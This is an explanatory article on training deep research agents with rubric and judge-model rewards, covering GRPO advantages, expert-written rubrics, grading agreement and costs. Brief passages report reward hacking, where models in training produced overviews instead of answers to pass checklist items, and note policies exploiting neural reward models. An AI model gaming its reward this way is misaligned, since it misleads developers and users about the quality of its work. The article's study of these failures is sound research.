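# Rubric and judge-model rewards for training deep research agents

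## What a rubric reward is and how it trains a research agent

A deep research agent is a language model that searches for sources over many steps, reads them and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most research questions have no answer key from which to compute the reward. A rubric reward instead scores the report against a list of criteria written for the question. A second language model checks the report against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score.

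### One task, from question to report

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) follows one run of its research agent on the question of how the narrow and broad approaches to corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting differ in scope and in the stakeholders they address. CSR means a company's social and environmental conduct.

The agent first wrote a plan to find definitions of the two approaches, find out who reads each kind of report, and compare the results with published reporting standards. It sent a query to Google and got back short excerpts from web pages, each with an identifier. One excerpt, from an economic analysis of mandatory CSR reporting, linked the choice between narrow and broad to views about a report's intended scope and audience, but defined neither term. The agent wrote down what was still missing, then searched for AA1000, a standard on stakeholder engagement.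 After three searches, it noted one remaining gap, that no source it had found defined the two terms outright, and wrote the report anyway. The report opens with a short answer, gives a section to each approach, and then uses three published standards as illustrations. Nearly every claim cites an excerpt by its identifier.

No program can mark that report right or wrong by comparing it with a stored answer, because an equally good report could pick other standards, order the material differently, or conclude that the literature uses the two terms loosely. A report can also be good in one respect and bad in another. This one cites the same excerpt, on how CSR reports inform stakeholders about a company's response to their concerns, for both a claim about narrow reports and a claim about broad ones. Someone has to read the excerpt to check whether it supports both. Long reports and changing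 sources make grading harder. In *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark of 101 open research tasks, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the output of deep research agents at 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and note that the right content often depends on sources that keep changing.

### Verifiable rewards, and why agents began with short questions

Some hard questions have answers that a program can check. Asai's lecture slides, *Deep Research Agents*, include a question from the BrowseComp benchmark that asks for a fictional character who occasionally breaks the fourth wall, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, and had a television show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man. An agent may need dozens of searches to find it, but a program can check it by comparing two strings. Asai also gives a question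 that a doctor might really ask, about the state of the art in immunotherapy for cervical cancer. A program can't check the answer to that question by comparing strings.

A verifiable reward comes from an exact check, such as whether an answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model on mathematics, coding and logic problems, rewarding it for correctness and for laying out its reasoning in a fixed format. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a simple rule could find it. For code, a compiler ran the program against test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For these problems, DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models, which are networks that learn to predict how good an answer is, because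 it had seen policies learn to exploit them in large training runs.

The "policy" is the model being trained, and a "rollout" is one complete attempt at a task. A research agent's rollout includes every search query and note as well as the final report. The same question produces a different rollout each time because a language model draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, which reinforcement learning adjusts.

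*Search-R1* (Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied this recipe to search. It took questions with known answers from two existing collections, such as what profession Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow have in common, and let the model search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the stored one. Two models trained this way beat standard retrieval methods by an average of 41% and 20%, in relative terms. According to Shao and colleagues, most open agents were trained the same way. The method is attractive because the questions already existed, checking an answer took almost no computation, and there was no judge for the policy to exploit.

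The skill did not carry over well to reports. In Shao and colleagues' tests on four long-answer benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 averaged 14.9 out of 100. A plain 8-billion-parameter model that was given search results but not trained to search averaged 36.5. The two models differ in more than their training, and Search-R1 also lost points on one benchmark for giving no citations, so the gap overstates the effect of training on short questions. Still, a reward for matching a string gives no credit for explaining, weighing or citing anything. Asai adds that the training questions were too simple, and that string matching is too strict for models that answer in whole sentences.

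### Criteria, weights and verdicts

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task. Each criterion is a single checkable statement about the report, weighted by how much it matters. A positive weight rewards something the report should contain or do, and a negative weight penalises a fault.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Two criteria have a weight of 5. One requires the correct formula for the total deficit, and the other requires a clear recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents, well below the 780 that the formula gives. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has a weight of 4. Stating what the patient's base deficit indicates is optional and has a weight of 2. Leaving out the risks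 of overcorrection carries a penalty of −1. Rubrics for research tasks are longer. Those in *ResearchRubrics* have 20 to 43 criteria each, with weights from −5 to 5.

The judge is the language model that decides whether a report meets each criterion. In DR Tulu's training it receives the question, the final report and one criterion, with an instruction to assess only that criterion. Its verdict is 1 if the report meets the criterion and 0 if not, and many rubrics also allow 0.5 for partly meeting it. For a penalty, a verdict of 1 means the report has the fault.

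Sharma and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both use the same formula to combine the verdicts:

**score = (sum of weight × verdict over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)**

The division makes rubrics of different lengths comparable. A report that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. A report scores below zero when its penalties outweigh the credit it earns. One open agent in Shao and colleagues' comparison averaged −13 out of 100 on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues use a variant of the formula in which penalties are worded as faults avoided and the score is divided by all the weights. They also point out that a verifiable reward is the simplest possible rubric, with one criterion, a weight of 1, and an exact check in place of the judge.

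Developers can also skip the rubric, show the judge the question and the answer, and ask for one overall mark, say from 1 to 10. This takes less preparation, but the judge must decide anew each time what a good answer would contain, and a score of 6 doesn't show what was missing. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each approach on medical and science questions, without search. The best rubric-guided version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench than the version trained on overall marks.

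That result may overstate the benefit of rubric training, because HealthBench itself scores by rubric and could favour a model trained that way. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without this problem, the gain was at most 7%. The version that gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark from 1 to 10 did better overall than the weighted sum. So the experiment is good evidence for telling the judge what to look for, but much weaker evidence for adding up separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights harder to tune, though easier to interpret. Separate verdicts let a developer see which criterion moved a score and check that verdict against an expert's.

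### A worked example

Suppose the rubric for the CSR question had four positive criteria:

- weight 5: the report explains how the two approaches differ in scope
- weight 4: it explains which stakeholders each approach addresses
- weight 3: it explains why a company might choose one or the other
- weight 2: it gives a published standard as an example of each

A fifth criterion, with a weight of −4, applies if the report contains a claim that its cited source does not support. The positive weights add up to 14. The policy produces four rollouts, and the judge returns the verdicts below.

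| Report | Scope (5) | Stakeholders (4) | Reasons (3) | Standards (2) | Unsupported claim (−4) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | – | – | – | 9/14 = 0.64 | 0.29 |
| B | – | met | met | met | yes | 5/14 = 0.36 | −1.26 |
| C | met | met | met | – | – | 12/14 = 0.86 | 1.45 |
| D | met | – | – | met | – | 7/14 = 0.50 | −0.48 |

Report B earns 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points and loses 4 for the unsupported claim. Without that claim, it would have tied with A. A report that met all four positive criteria but made the unsupported claim would score 10/14, or 0.71, and so would beat A, even though a careful reader might prefer A, which is less complete but has no listed fault.

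The last column comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A score of 0.64 means little by itself, because it may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. The algorithm needs a baseline, some idea of what score to expect. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict it, usually one about as large as the policy itself. GRPO dispenses with the second network and takes the average score of the group, meaning all the rollouts for the same question. Each rollout's advantage is its distance from that average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

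**advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**

Here the mean is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.18. Report A is slightly above the mean and C is far above it, so the update makes A's tokens a little more probable and C's much more probable. D is somewhat below the mean and B is far below it, so the update makes D's tokens less probable and B's much less probable.

Two limits keep the policy from changing too much after a few lucky reports. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty term discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. In practice, groups are also larger than four. DeepSeek-R1 and *Rubrics as Rewards* both used 16 rollouts per question, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links the large groups to how GRPO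 computes the advantage, which depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the others in its group.

The advantage applies to the whole rollout. Report D explained the difference in scope, the most important item on the rubric, but its tokens still become less probable, including those in that explanation. The same happens to B's good passages. The update contains no information about which sentence met which criterion, or which search led to it. The method works because, over thousands of groups, passages that meet heavily weighted criteria appear more often in higher-scoring rollouts than in lower-scoring ones, and the misplaced credit and blame roughly cancel out.

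Because each report's advantage depends on the group mean, one wrong verdict also affects the other reports in the group. Suppose the judge had overlooked B's unsupported claim. B would have scored 0.64, and the group mean would have risen to 0.66. A's score would have stayed the same, but its advantage would have fallen from 0.29 to −0.14, so the update would have pushed the policy slightly away from A.

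A criterion that all four reports meet does not change their advantages. If we add one with a weight of 6, such as that the report is in English, the positive weights sum to 20 and the scores become 15/20, 11/20, 18/20 and 13/20. The advantages are still 0.29, −1.26, 1.45 and −0.48, because the new criterion raised the mean along with the scores and shrank all the differences in the same proportion. A criterion that all four reports fail has no effect either. If all the reports end up with the same total, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. DR Tulu's training procedure therefore drops criteria from its changing list when they fail to separate the rollouts. This reduces the amount of judging, but a criterion that has no effect now may still be useful later. A penalty for invented sources, for example, affects the advantages only when some rollout invents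 a source.

### Where rubric rewards came from

The use of language models to grade answers against written standards predates research agents. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model compared pairs of answers using a short list of written principles, and the comparisons then served as training data for a reward model. The principles were general and did not depend on the question.

OpenAI was using criteria for individual tasks by early 2025 at the latest. Its *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) describes training on browsing tasks that ranged from ones with known answers to open-ended ones with rubrics, with a reasoning model grading both. The card doesn't state who wrote the rubrics or how the grades became a reward.

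Two papers from July 2025 set out the method publicly. *Rubrics as Rewards* combined rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions with GRPO. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues objected to the assumption that any fixed set of criteria could be comprehensive. They had a model write a separate checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user instructions and give each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. A judge then scored pairs of answers item by item, with help from small programs for items that code could check, such as whether a text contains a certain letter three times. They trained on the better and worse answer of each pair using direct preference optimization, which, unlike GRPO, learns from such comparisons without generating new attempts during training. The resulting model improved on all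 five benchmarks they tried, and no other source of automatic feedback in their comparison achieved this.

Neither paper trained an agent that searches, and both dealt with answers much shorter than a research report. Later work also uses rubrics for questions that have an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes studies that add rubrics to verifiable rewards, for instance to penalise spurious reasoning that reaches the right answer. In one study it describes, the combination did better than either reward alone.

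Early in the checklist experiments, some models in training began to produce a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because an overview was enough to satisfy the checklist items. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added the same requirement to every checklist, that the answer address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a fitting tone.

This was a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure, or while making it worse. Rubrics make this possible because training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, and the rubric only approximates what makes an answer good, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) stresses.

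## Having experts write the criteria

The people who write the criteria decide what counts as a good report. Three public benchmarks show how developers have organised this work: ResearchRubrics for general research questions, HealthBench for medicine, and PRBench for law and finance. These benchmarks are meant for testing models, but rubrics for training look much the same. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), human writers followed similar rules when they wrote the criteria for the training data, averaging 10.4 criteria per task for everyday requests and 18.0 for problems in science and mathematics.

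### Three experts per task

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, built ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria, or about 26 per prompt. Ideas for the prompts came from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions.

Sharma and colleagues passed each task through three people. The first wrote the prompt and a draft rubric. The second reviewed both and went back and forth with the first until they had a version to approve. The third reviewed the result independently and made any last changes.

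No language model wrote or suggested a criterion. Several earlier benchmarks had models draft the rubrics and people check them, but Sharma and colleagues worried that checkers may anchor on the draft and accept its priorities. Model-written rubrics also risk circularity. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a ProfBench finding that scores come out too high when the same model writes the rubric and scores the answers. ProfBench barred its 38 experts from using language models.

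Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who is good at designing and evaluating tasks. Participants worked only in domains they knew, but they were not specialists in the subject of each prompt. Their knowledge is probably enough for a question about finding an apartment within a budget. It is less likely to be enough for the 13 prompts on historical analysis, where a historian might consider something essential that a well-read engineer would not think to ask for.

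### What the weights and types of criteria do

ResearchRubrics describes each range of weights, which gives different writers a shared idea of what a given weight means. A criterion with a weight of 4 or 5 is "critically important", meaning that a report without it is fundamentally flawed. Weights of 2 or 3 are for features that are important but not essential, and a weight of 1 is for a nice-to-have detail. Negative weights mirror these, with −4 and −5 for errors that make a report harmful or invalidate its reasoning.

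Criteria with weights of ±4 or ±5 are mandatory and the rest are optional. The rubrics separate the two because a total score doesn't show which kind a report missed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or a sound report that lacks polish. But the scoring formula doesn't enforce this distinction. If a rubric has 70 positive points, a report that misses one mandatory criterion with a weight of 5 and meets all the others still scores 65/70, or 0.93.

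Other expert rubrics have the same weakness. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 of them from two benchmarks of workplace and command-line tasks. They calculated that a response that failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight would still get 95% of the marks on average.

A benchmark can set a threshold instead. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. This stops a model from earning credit for very thin answers, but the criteria an answer meets may not be the important ones. The threshold would also be awkward in a training reward, because a policy learns nothing from a hard question if all its attempts fall below it.

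ResearchRubrics also sorts criteria by what they check, and the two largest categories are explicit and implicit requirements. An explicit requirement is stated in the prompt. If the user asks for a comparison of two products and a recommendation, the report must contain both. An implicit requirement is something a well-informed person would expect in the report even if the prompt doesn't ask for it, such as side effects or costs in an explanation of a medical treatment. The other four categories cover synthesis across sources, use of references, communication quality, and instructions about format or tone.

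People often use a research agent because they don't know what to ask, which is the argument for including implicit criteria. Agents also seem to fall short on these criteria. When Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial agents, implicit requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45–50% of the failures, though some of that share reflects how many implicit criteria there are. Implicit criteria also depend the most on who writes them, because the prompt doesn't specify, for example, whether a good answer must mention costs.

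The negative criteria in ResearchRubrics target factual errors, irrelevant tangents and disallowed content. A rubric without such criteria can only add marks, so a report that includes the required passages loses no marks for also including false or useless ones. However, the writer of a negative criterion has to predict the fault. For example, one PRBench criterion penalises any answer that discusses Section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question, so its writer had to guess that a model would bring it up.

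A report's score can depend on whether the writer words a fault as a penalty or as a virtue. Suppose a rubric has 10 positive points and a penalty of 4 for inventing a source. A report that meets every positive criterion but invents a source scores 6/10, or 0.60. If the penalty is replaced by a positive criterion, also worth 4, for inventing no sources, the same report scores 10/14, or 0.71, and a blank page scores 4/14, or 0.29, because it invents nothing. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, therefore had their writers word every criterion as the presence of something, good or bad. Too few negative criteria can also encourage reward hacking, which a later section covers.

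### Turning a vague criterion into a checkable one

PRBench's rules for writers are typical. Each criterion must be correct, test one thing, contain all the information needed to apply it, and be objective enough that most readers would give the same verdict. Together the criteria should cover everything a perfect answer needs without counting anything twice.

Suppose that the rubric for the question about corporate social responsibility reporting contained this criterion:

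- weight 6: the report covers stakeholders thoroughly and is well sourced

Two careful judges could disagree about "thoroughly" and "well sourced". The criterion also combines two requirements, so a judge has no clear verdict for a report with excellent coverage and no citations. A checkable version might be:

- weight 2: the report names at least one group that narrow reports address (e.g., investors or lenders)
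- weight 2: it names at least one group that broad reports address (e.g., employees or local residents)
- weight 2: it cites a source that supports what it says about these groups

The examples show the judge what kind of answer counts, but the judge should not treat them as the only acceptable ones. ResearchRubrics tells the judge that such examples are correct but not exhaustive.

But a report could now name one group for each approach in passing and earn as much as one that explains why those groups matter. Aich and colleagues used expert critiques of 85 rubrics, some of them from ResearchRubrics, to list nine ways in which rubrics fail, and the list covers both sides of this problem. Subjective wording, bundled requirements and facts with no reference to check them against make verdicts inconsistent. But a criterion can also be too rigid, so that it rejects good answers that take another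 route, or hackable, so that padding earns full marks.

Criteria written by experts do not always follow the rules. One PRBench question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without a forced sale. A criterion with a weight of 10 requires the answer to state all four steps on a list, including same-day secured borrowing and upgrading collateral, so an answer with only three gets no credit for it. Another criterion, with a weight of 7, requires at least two of six listed tactics for timing payments, which leaves more room for different good answers.

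Including numbers in a criterion does not guarantee agreement either. *Autorubric* (2026) sorted 2,793 verdicts by keywords in the criteria. The disagreement rate was 27.9% for criteria that required critical analysis and 21.5% for criteria that only required the answer to mention something. It was highest for criteria with quantities, at 36.7%, but that group had only 30 verdicts.

### The wording experiment

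Sharma and colleagues tested how the wording of a criterion affects agreement between a judge and human graders. Nine people had graded 303 reports from three commercial agents. The measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each type of verdict equal weight. Under binary grading, where partly meeting a criterion counts as failing it, the results were:

| Agent that wrote the reports | Examples removed | Original criteria | Expanded by a language model |
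|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

A language model made the first version by deleting the short examples from the original criteria. Sharma and colleagues put the benefit of examples at 3–4%. That matches the relative difference for two of the agents, but in points the differences are 2.8, 2.7 and 1.2. They report no margins of error for these figures, so the smallest may be noise. Expansion had a much larger effect, lowering agreement by 19 to 22 points under binary grading and by 15 to 19 when the judge could also give partial credit.

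Examples may help because they supply part of the answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) removed the criteria and levels from exam rubrics, leaving only the official answer. The judges' marks still separated the different writers' answers about as well as before. Open research questions have no official answer, but a few correct examples may partly substitute for one.

For expansion, the model received finished criteria rather than writing its own. It was told to turn each one into a single sentence of about 100 words and to add examples, definitions, boundary conditions and "any information that may be missing". Following those instructions would tend to bundle several requirements into one criterion, which good rubric writers avoid. The result therefore should not be generalized to all machine-written criteria.

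The comparison also has a flaw. Sharma and colleagues describe only one set of human verdicts, so the human graders apparently used the original wording while the judge used the expanded one. If the model added a requirement, the judge could correctly fail a report that the humans had correctly passed, which would lower agreement even if the new criterion were better. The experiment is good evidence against lengthening expert criteria with this kind of prompt, but it doesn't show whether a model can write a good rubric itself or whether a more careful rewrite would help.

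Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested rubrics that models wrote from scratch. Three models each wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, answered the questions and then edited its answers to meet all of the machine-written criteria. If those criteria captured what HealthBench's physicians wanted, the edited answers should also have met more of the physicians' criteria. With rubrics from the best model, Claude Opus 5, the answers gained a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that they had failed. The other two models' rubrics produced no clear gain. But when GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail the machine-written criteria, they lost 55–70% of the physicians' criteria they had met.

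This is a more serious warning about training on machine-written rubrics, since training also pushes answers to meet the criteria. However, editing an answer once is not the same as training. The study also has no human baseline in which answers were edited to satisfy a second physician's rubric, so it is unclear how much of the gap would also appear between two physicians' rubrics.

### Criteria from physicians, lawyers and financial professionals

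HealthBench and PRBench had specialists write their criteria. OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians in 60 countries. PRBench's legal contributors all have a law degree, and its finance contributors have a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. Both groups worked only on topics that matched their expertise.

| | ResearchRubrics | HealthBench | PRBench |
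|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | generalists with technical backgrounds | 262 physicians | 182 legal and financial professionals |
| What the judge grades | a long research report | a reply in a health conversation | a reply to a professional question |
| Tasks | 101 | 5,000 | 1,100 |
| Criteria | 2,593 | 48,562 | 19,356 |
| Criteria per task | 20 to 43 | median 11 | 10 to 30 |
| Weights | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 |

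According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. Another 16% concern awareness of context, such as asking for missing information, and the rest cover communication and following instructions. The guide's example rubric, for a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and about to start insulin, gives 7 points for instructions on monitoring safety, 6 for addressing the fear of needles, and −8 for making up clinical information. Penalties are common in the real rubrics too. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics from 3,474 HealthBench conversations, and 30% of their criteria described something to avoid.

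Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. They describe important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, such as sending someone to emergency care when needed. A subset of 3,671 conversations uses only these criteria. The consensus criteria are less noisy, and because their wording recurs, researchers can study how consistently people apply them. They are also less detailed, since a criterion that suits hundreds of conversations can't specify the right dose for one patient. The follow-up, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its rubrics as specific to each case.

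PRBench's criteria emphasize whether another professional could rely on the answer. Besides accuracy, the finance rubrics check whether an answer shows its formulas and reasoning so that someone else can audit it. The legal rubrics assess separately whether an answer states the law correctly, applies it to the facts, and gets the procedure right. To make the weights less arbitrary, writers first chose one of six severity levels for each criterion, then a number within that level's range. A second expert edited each rubric, and an automated check looked for breaches of the writing rules.

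Rubrics written by specialists still have some problems. *GAPS* (2025), which builds medical rubrics from clinical guidelines, criticizes HealthBench for not explaining why some criteria carry more weight than others and for not formally linking them to medical evidence. Criteria within a HealthBench rubric also overlap. When Skalnes and colleagues had a model edit an answer so that it failed one physician-written criterion it had previously met, the verdict on at least one other criterion in the same rubric also changed in 53% of cases. A single mistake can therefore lower the score by more than the weight listed for it.

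Physicians don't write the kind of answer these rubrics reward, either. Physicians who answered HealthBench questions without AI scored only 0.13, according to Inspect Evals, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60. The rubrics' emphasis on completeness may explain part of this gap, because a busy doctor is unlikely to type out everything that a group of colleagues could list as desirable.

### How much experts disagree

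Experts can disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, whether the criterion belongs in the rubric, and how much it should count. Researchers have measured the first kind of disagreement far better than the other two.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on the consensus criteria. Usually two physicians graded each case, which paired one answer with one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, even though physicians had agreed that these criteria were important.

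Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts, 81.8%, came from the particular case or from chance. The choice of criterion explained 15.8% and the identity of the physician only 2.4%, so strict and lenient graders were not the main cause of disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where medicine had no settled answer, the figure was 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty. This favours writing fuller prompts, as PRBench did when it encouraged lawyers to indicate the jurisdiction. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Criteria that called for more value judgement also produced more disagreement, though that effect was even smaller, so better wording alone would probably not remove most of the disagreement.

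PRBench provides the best figure on whether experts agree that a criterion belongs in a rubric. Independent experts reviewed the finished rubrics for whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This suggests that the included criteria were sound, but it doesn't measure whether any were missing. Another expert had also edited the rubrics before this review, which should have removed the most doubtful criteria.

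Aich and colleagues found that 10 of the 48 expert rubrics they could score gave more weight to the less essential criteria. However, GPT-5.5, playing five expert personas, decided which criteria were essential. The result therefore shows that human experts and a language model often rank criteria differently. It can't show which is right, or how often two human experts would differ.

A direct test would have two specialists independently write rubrics for the same question, then score the same reports with both. ResearchRubrics and PRBench can't provide this test because the second expert starts from the first one's draft, which risks the same anchoring that led Sharma and colleagues to keep language models out of the process. The editing method of Skalnes and colleagues would suit the test well. If answers edited to satisfy one physician's rubric gained little on another's, the 11% for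 the best machine-written rubrics would be much weaker evidence that machines write rubrics badly.

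## What expert criteria and expert grading cost per task

A developer pays for a rubric once and can reuse it to score any number of reports. But each report costs money to grade, whether an expert or a judge model does it, and a training run can produce tens of thousands of reports.

### Hours per rubric

ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human labor, according to Sharma and colleagues. That is about 28 hours for each of the 101 tasks, or 1.1 hours per criterion. Each criterion is a single sentence, but three people worked on every task, and they had to find out what a good report would contain before they could write the criteria.

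Sharma and colleagues don't break the total down. It presumably covers writing the prompts as well as the rubrics, and it may include the time nine people spent grading 303 reports. At an hour per report, grading would account for about 11% of the total and leave roughly 25 hours per task for everything else, so including or excluding it makes little difference to the estimate.

Reviewing existing criteria takes far less time. *Deep Research Bench II*, a benchmark of 132 research tasks, has 9,430 criteria derived from expert-written articles, partly by automatic extraction. Experts then spent over 400 hours reviewing them, or about 3 hours per task and two and a half minutes per criterion. This total excludes the time spent writing the original articles, so the comparison favours reviewing.

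### From hours to dollars

The best available pay figures are for Mercor, a company that hires professionals by the hour to train AI models for clients such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its contractors sometimes write the rubrics, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Fortune's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (Angelo, 2026) gave the average pay on Mercor's website as $86 an hour. Staton's profile of the company in the Financial Times put it at $95, and Mercor's website showed $90 in late November 2026. At $95 an hour, a rubric that takes 28 hours costs about $2,600, or about $100 per criterion.

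These averages include other kinds of work, such as that of a contractor in Angelo's article who transcribes videos and rates their quality. Specialists cost more. Staton gives a top rate of $375 an hour for radiologists, which would bring a 28-hour rubric to about $10,400. Pay also varies between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job listings, found that on 4 December 2026 the typical advertised rate for law, medicine and finance was $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another. At those rates, the same 28 hours would cost between about $700 and $8,300.

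The developer also pays more than the expert receives. Sacra, an investor research firm, estimates that contractors get 60–70% of Mercor's revenue. At that rate, the developer would pay $136 to $158 for an hour that earns the expert $95, and a 28-hour rubric would cost $3,800 to $4,400. Contrary Research, another such firm, cites a mark-up of about 35% from February 2024. Added to the expert's pay, that would make the hourly price $128. But Contrary compares the figure to gross margins in outsourcing, and gross margins are a share of the price. If the 35% is too, the expert gets 65%, which is within Sacra's range.

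### What developers pay for a task

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and start-ups in early 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Several said a reinforcement learning task costs $200 to $2,000. A price of $20,000 was rare and came up for especially complex software engineering tasks. These figures cover reinforcement learning tasks in general, such as fixing a bug or building a spreadsheet, many of which a simple program can grade.

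At $136 to $158 an hour, $200 buys less than two hours of expert time, and $2,000, the top of the usual price range, buys 13 to 15, about half the hours spent on each ResearchRubrics task. Prices may be lower partly because vendors can sell the same task to several labs. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much. If the usual range is for non-exclusive sales, which is unclear from the interviewees' quotes, an exclusive task would cost $800 to $10,000. A benchmark may also need more care than a training set, because each ResearchRubrics task counts for 1% of the result, while some poor rubrics would probably do little harm in a training set of thousands of tasks.

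Supervision also adds to the cost. One founder said finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling quality. A researcher at a newer lab worried about contractors using language models to do the work, which would defeat the purpose of paying for an expert's rubric.

### Paying experts to grade the reports

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured how long experts take to grade professional work in *GDPval*, a benchmark covering 44 occupations. For 220 of its tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained their choices in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average, or perhaps closer to half an hour per piece. However, the work ranged well beyond research reports, and the experts ranked whole pieces instead of checking a list of criteria.

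Sharma and colleagues don't report grading times, but we can estimate them roughly from the reports' lengths. Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words, OpenAI's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800. Reading one of Gemini's takes 31 minutes at 240 words a minute, and if each of 26 verdicts takes another minute, the total is just under an hour. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of 111 citations for Gemini's agent, so checking the sources would add nearly two hours even at a minute per citation.

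Experts take longer to grade a report against a longer rubric. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten PhD-level annotators check 12 reports for *DRBench Pro*, a benchmark with about 306 criteria per task. Two annotators judged each of the 3,695 report-criterion pairs, and a third settled disagreements. The paper doesn't report how long this took. If each verdict took 30 seconds, the first two verdicts on every pair would have taken about 62 hours in total, or about five hours per report.

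An hour per report is therefore a reasonable round figure for a rubric of ordinary length, provided the expert doesn't check every source. Suppose a developer trains on 9,000 questions with 8 rollouts each and pays one expert $95 an hour to grade each report. One pass through the questions would cost:

**9,000 questions × 8 reports × 1 hour × $95 = $6.84 million**

If grading took half an hour per report, it would cost $3.4 million. Hiring through a company with Mercor's margins would raise the original figure to between $9.8 million and $11.4 million. Using a second expert for each report would double the cost, but there is good reason to do so, since experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A second pass would cost the same again, because the policy would write new reports for the experts to grade.

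Expert grading would also slow training. If each GRPO update uses 32 questions, experts must grade 256 reports before training can continue. One pass takes about 281 updates, so even with 256 experts on call day and night, waiting for grades would add nearly 12 days.

### Paying a judge instead

Huang and colleagues spent $629.11 grading 2,304 reports with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is about $0.27 per report, or roughly 1,100 verdicts per dollar. At that price, judging all 72,000 reports in the example would cost just under $20,000, about 1/350 of what the experts would cost.

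The cost depends on the number of criteria and on how many the judge sees at a time. Huang and colleagues gave their judge the report with several criteria in each call. Sharma and colleagues put one criterion in each call, as DR Tulu did in training, so the judge rereads the whole report for each one. The table compares the costs for a report of 12,000 tokens, about the average for Gemini in ResearchRubrics. It assumes 100 tokens per verdict and a judge that costs $1 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

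| Criteria per report | Criteria per call | Cost per report | Cost for 72,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | all 26 | $0.04 | $2,700 |
| 26 | 1 | $0.34 | $24,300 |
| 306 | all 306 | $0.32 | $22,900 |
| 306 | 1 | $3.98 | $286,400 |

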